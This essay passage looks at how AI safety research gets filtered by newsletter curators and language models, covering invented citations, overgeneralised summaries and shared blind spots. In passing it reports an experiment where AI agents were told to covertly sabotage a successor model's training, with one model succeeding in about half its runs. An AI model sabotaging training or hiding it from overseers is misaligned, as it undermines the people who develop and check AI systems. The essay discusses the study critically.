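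Each item has a summary, much of it in the researchers' own words, followed by a comment headed "Why this matters". The quotations reduce the risk of misreporting, and the heading marks where Clark's opinion begins. But his views also appear earlier. The paper on Huawei's chips is about whether an AI agent can make a working program faster on a limited budget. In a subheading above the summary, Clark says the work will help China do "its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He may well be right, but readers see his interpretation before they learn what the researchers did.

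Clark's job creates a conflict of interest, because he often reports tests of Anthropic's models against their competitors. Anthropic's models do well in several of the tests in issues 481 and 482. But in issue 481 he described an experiment in which researchers told AI agents to sabotage the training of a new model without being noticed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was one of the two most successful models, planting the sabotage in about half of its runs. Clark doesn't seem to hide results that look bad for his company, although two issues are a small sample and don't show what he chose not to cover.

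### Zvi Mowshowitz's posts

Zvi Mowshowitz tries to cover everything. *Who I follow* calls him the one person to read if you could read only one, but also "staggeringly prolific". In the first half of one April, he published 11 posts totaling about 97,000 words, which would take six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, keeping up with him would take 13 hours a month, compared with the roughly 20 hours a month that researchers in the 2018 survey spent on all their articles.

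The post recommends skimming his posts for the most interesting parts. Readers who skim choose much of what they read themselves, but they probably see the beginning of a post more often than the end. An editor who covers everything can therefore still strongly influence what they read through the order of the items.

Mowshowitz has published rules for how he treats other people's words. He tries to be accurate in stating their views as well as in quoting them, and he asks anyone unhappy with what he wrote to contact him. He will do his best to fix the online version and, if the matter is important to the person, can also print a correction in a later post for email readers. Shah often checked his summaries with the people concerned before publishing, but nobody could do that with 6,000 words a day. Mowshowitz's rules also let people ask him to keep their names out of his posts altogether.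 That is considerate, but readers can't tell when someone is missing for this reason.

Curators also send readers to one another. In *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, Mowshowitz reports that about half of his subscribers came from other blogs' recommendations, although he never asked for any. He recommends 16 blogs, and has turned down offers to trade recommendations because none of the blogs was both good enough and right for his readers. When the first Shallow review appeared, he linked to it within three days. Such links help good work spread, but a newcomer who subscribes to three newsletters because their writers recommend one another may be getting less variety than it seems.

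### When the reader is a language model

Language models already do some of the curators' work, and they make mistakes that a human reader rarely would. AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, found that its entry in the 2025 Shallow review listed three outputs with working links but made-up titles. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a web address containing "example-critique", apparently a placeholder from a language model. The review's team said that people had written the whole review and that it had disclosed how it used language models.

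AE Studio could spot these errors at once because it knew its own publications. A newcomer who read the entry would have believed the approach had a published critic. A plausible but invented claim about a real paper would have been harder to notice than an invented title.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest references for 10,000 papers from what it had learned in training. Many of the 274,951 suggested references didn't exist. Those that did were about as relevant in subject as the papers' real references, but they tended to be more recent and to have more citations, shorter titles and fewer authors.

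If researchers cite the papers a model suggests, famous papers become more famous, and later models learn from the resulting citations. But GPT-4o was working from memory, and a model is more likely to recall papers that many others mention. A tool that searches this week's preprints can't favour highly cited ones, because none has any citations yet. It could still favour familiar topics or famous authors, and a ranking tool that scores authors' reputations favours famous authors by design.

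Summaries by language models can also claim more than their sources do. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the source, such as "the drug reduces pain" where the original said "the drug reduced pain in these patients". Most of the models produced such conclusions even when prompted to be accurate. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

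Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with people who had summarised the same kind of research. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than this odds ratio suggests. If people generalised broadly in 20% of summaries, for example, the models would have done so in about 55%.

Human curators also leave out qualifications. In his headline for the sabotage experiment, Clark wrote that AI systems can do "subterfuge during their own development". That fairly describes their abilities, but someone who reads only the headline won't learn that the researchers had told them to do it. In AI safety this is often the most important detail, since a model that sabotages its successor when told to is much less alarming than one that does so unprompted.

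All the models in both studies are several generations old. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but that comparison ended in early 2025. A test that Clark describes in issue 482 gives some reason to expect current models to do better. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked AI agents to measure a material's thermal properties using a simulator that was sometimes wrong. The agents had to give a range for each answer, so overconfident agents did badly. When the simulator left out some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models needed their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models failed at every setting.

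The best models have evidently become better at identifying the limits of their evidence. But summarising a paper for a busy reader is a different task, because the reader wants something short and qualifications take up space. Repeating the Peters and Chin-Yee comparison with current models would be a better guide to how well they summarise papers, and would be fairly inexpensive.

### Ten readers with one assistant

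Even a model that summarises well could narrow what a field reads, because so many people can use the same one. Suppose ten researchers each have an assistant that misses a good paper from an unfamiliar school 40% of the time. If the assistants err independently, all ten will miss it about once in 10,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same instructions, all ten will miss it 40% of the time, and the field will in effect have a single editor even though ten people appear to have searched the literature.

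When researchers use the same language model to read papers, their impressions come from one source, unlike in an information cascade, where people form their own impressions but defer to other people's choices. A researcher who asks nine colleagues for their AI assistants' assessments of a paper may get the same assessment nine times and mistake it for independent agreement.

A model's summaries also lack some of the safeguards of a human editor's digest. Laurent could find out what Berzelius printed about his work, and AE Studio could read its entry and complain. When a model summarises a paper in a private conversation, the paper's authors never see the summary. There are no back issues to check and no comment section where somebody can explain a term.

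Readers can reduce the problem by giving their assistants different instructions, but how much this helps depends on why the model overlooks a paper. Suppose that in 25% of cases the model doesn't recognise the paper as a contribution, whatever its instructions. In the other 75%, each assistant has an independent 20% chance of missing it. Each researcher still misses the paper 40% of the time, but the chance that all ten miss it falls from 40% to 25%. It would stay at 25% with a hundred researchers, because only a different model or a person could find the papers this model doesn't recognise.

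Most people will probably instruct a language model by describing their own interests, much as the NEP editors' software infers theirs from past choices. This spreads the field's attention over more topics, but it may narrow what each person sees. A researcher could instead ask for the best recent paper from a school they disagree with, and for its reasons as a supporter would give them. A model can do this for each reader, which would be impossible for an editor with thousands of subscribers.

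The models might also become more varied. In issue 482, Clark reports that two Stanford professors have raised $110 million for Noeri, a company that wants many small models, "each tuned to a place, a people or a problem", instead of one source of truth. But small models may be worse at reading, and models trained on much the same text could still miss the same things.

Such blind spots are at least easier to test for in a model than in a human editor. Researchers can give a model the same hundred papers under ten sets of instructions, count the papers it never picks, and ask the people who wrote the papers whether they accept the model's summaries.
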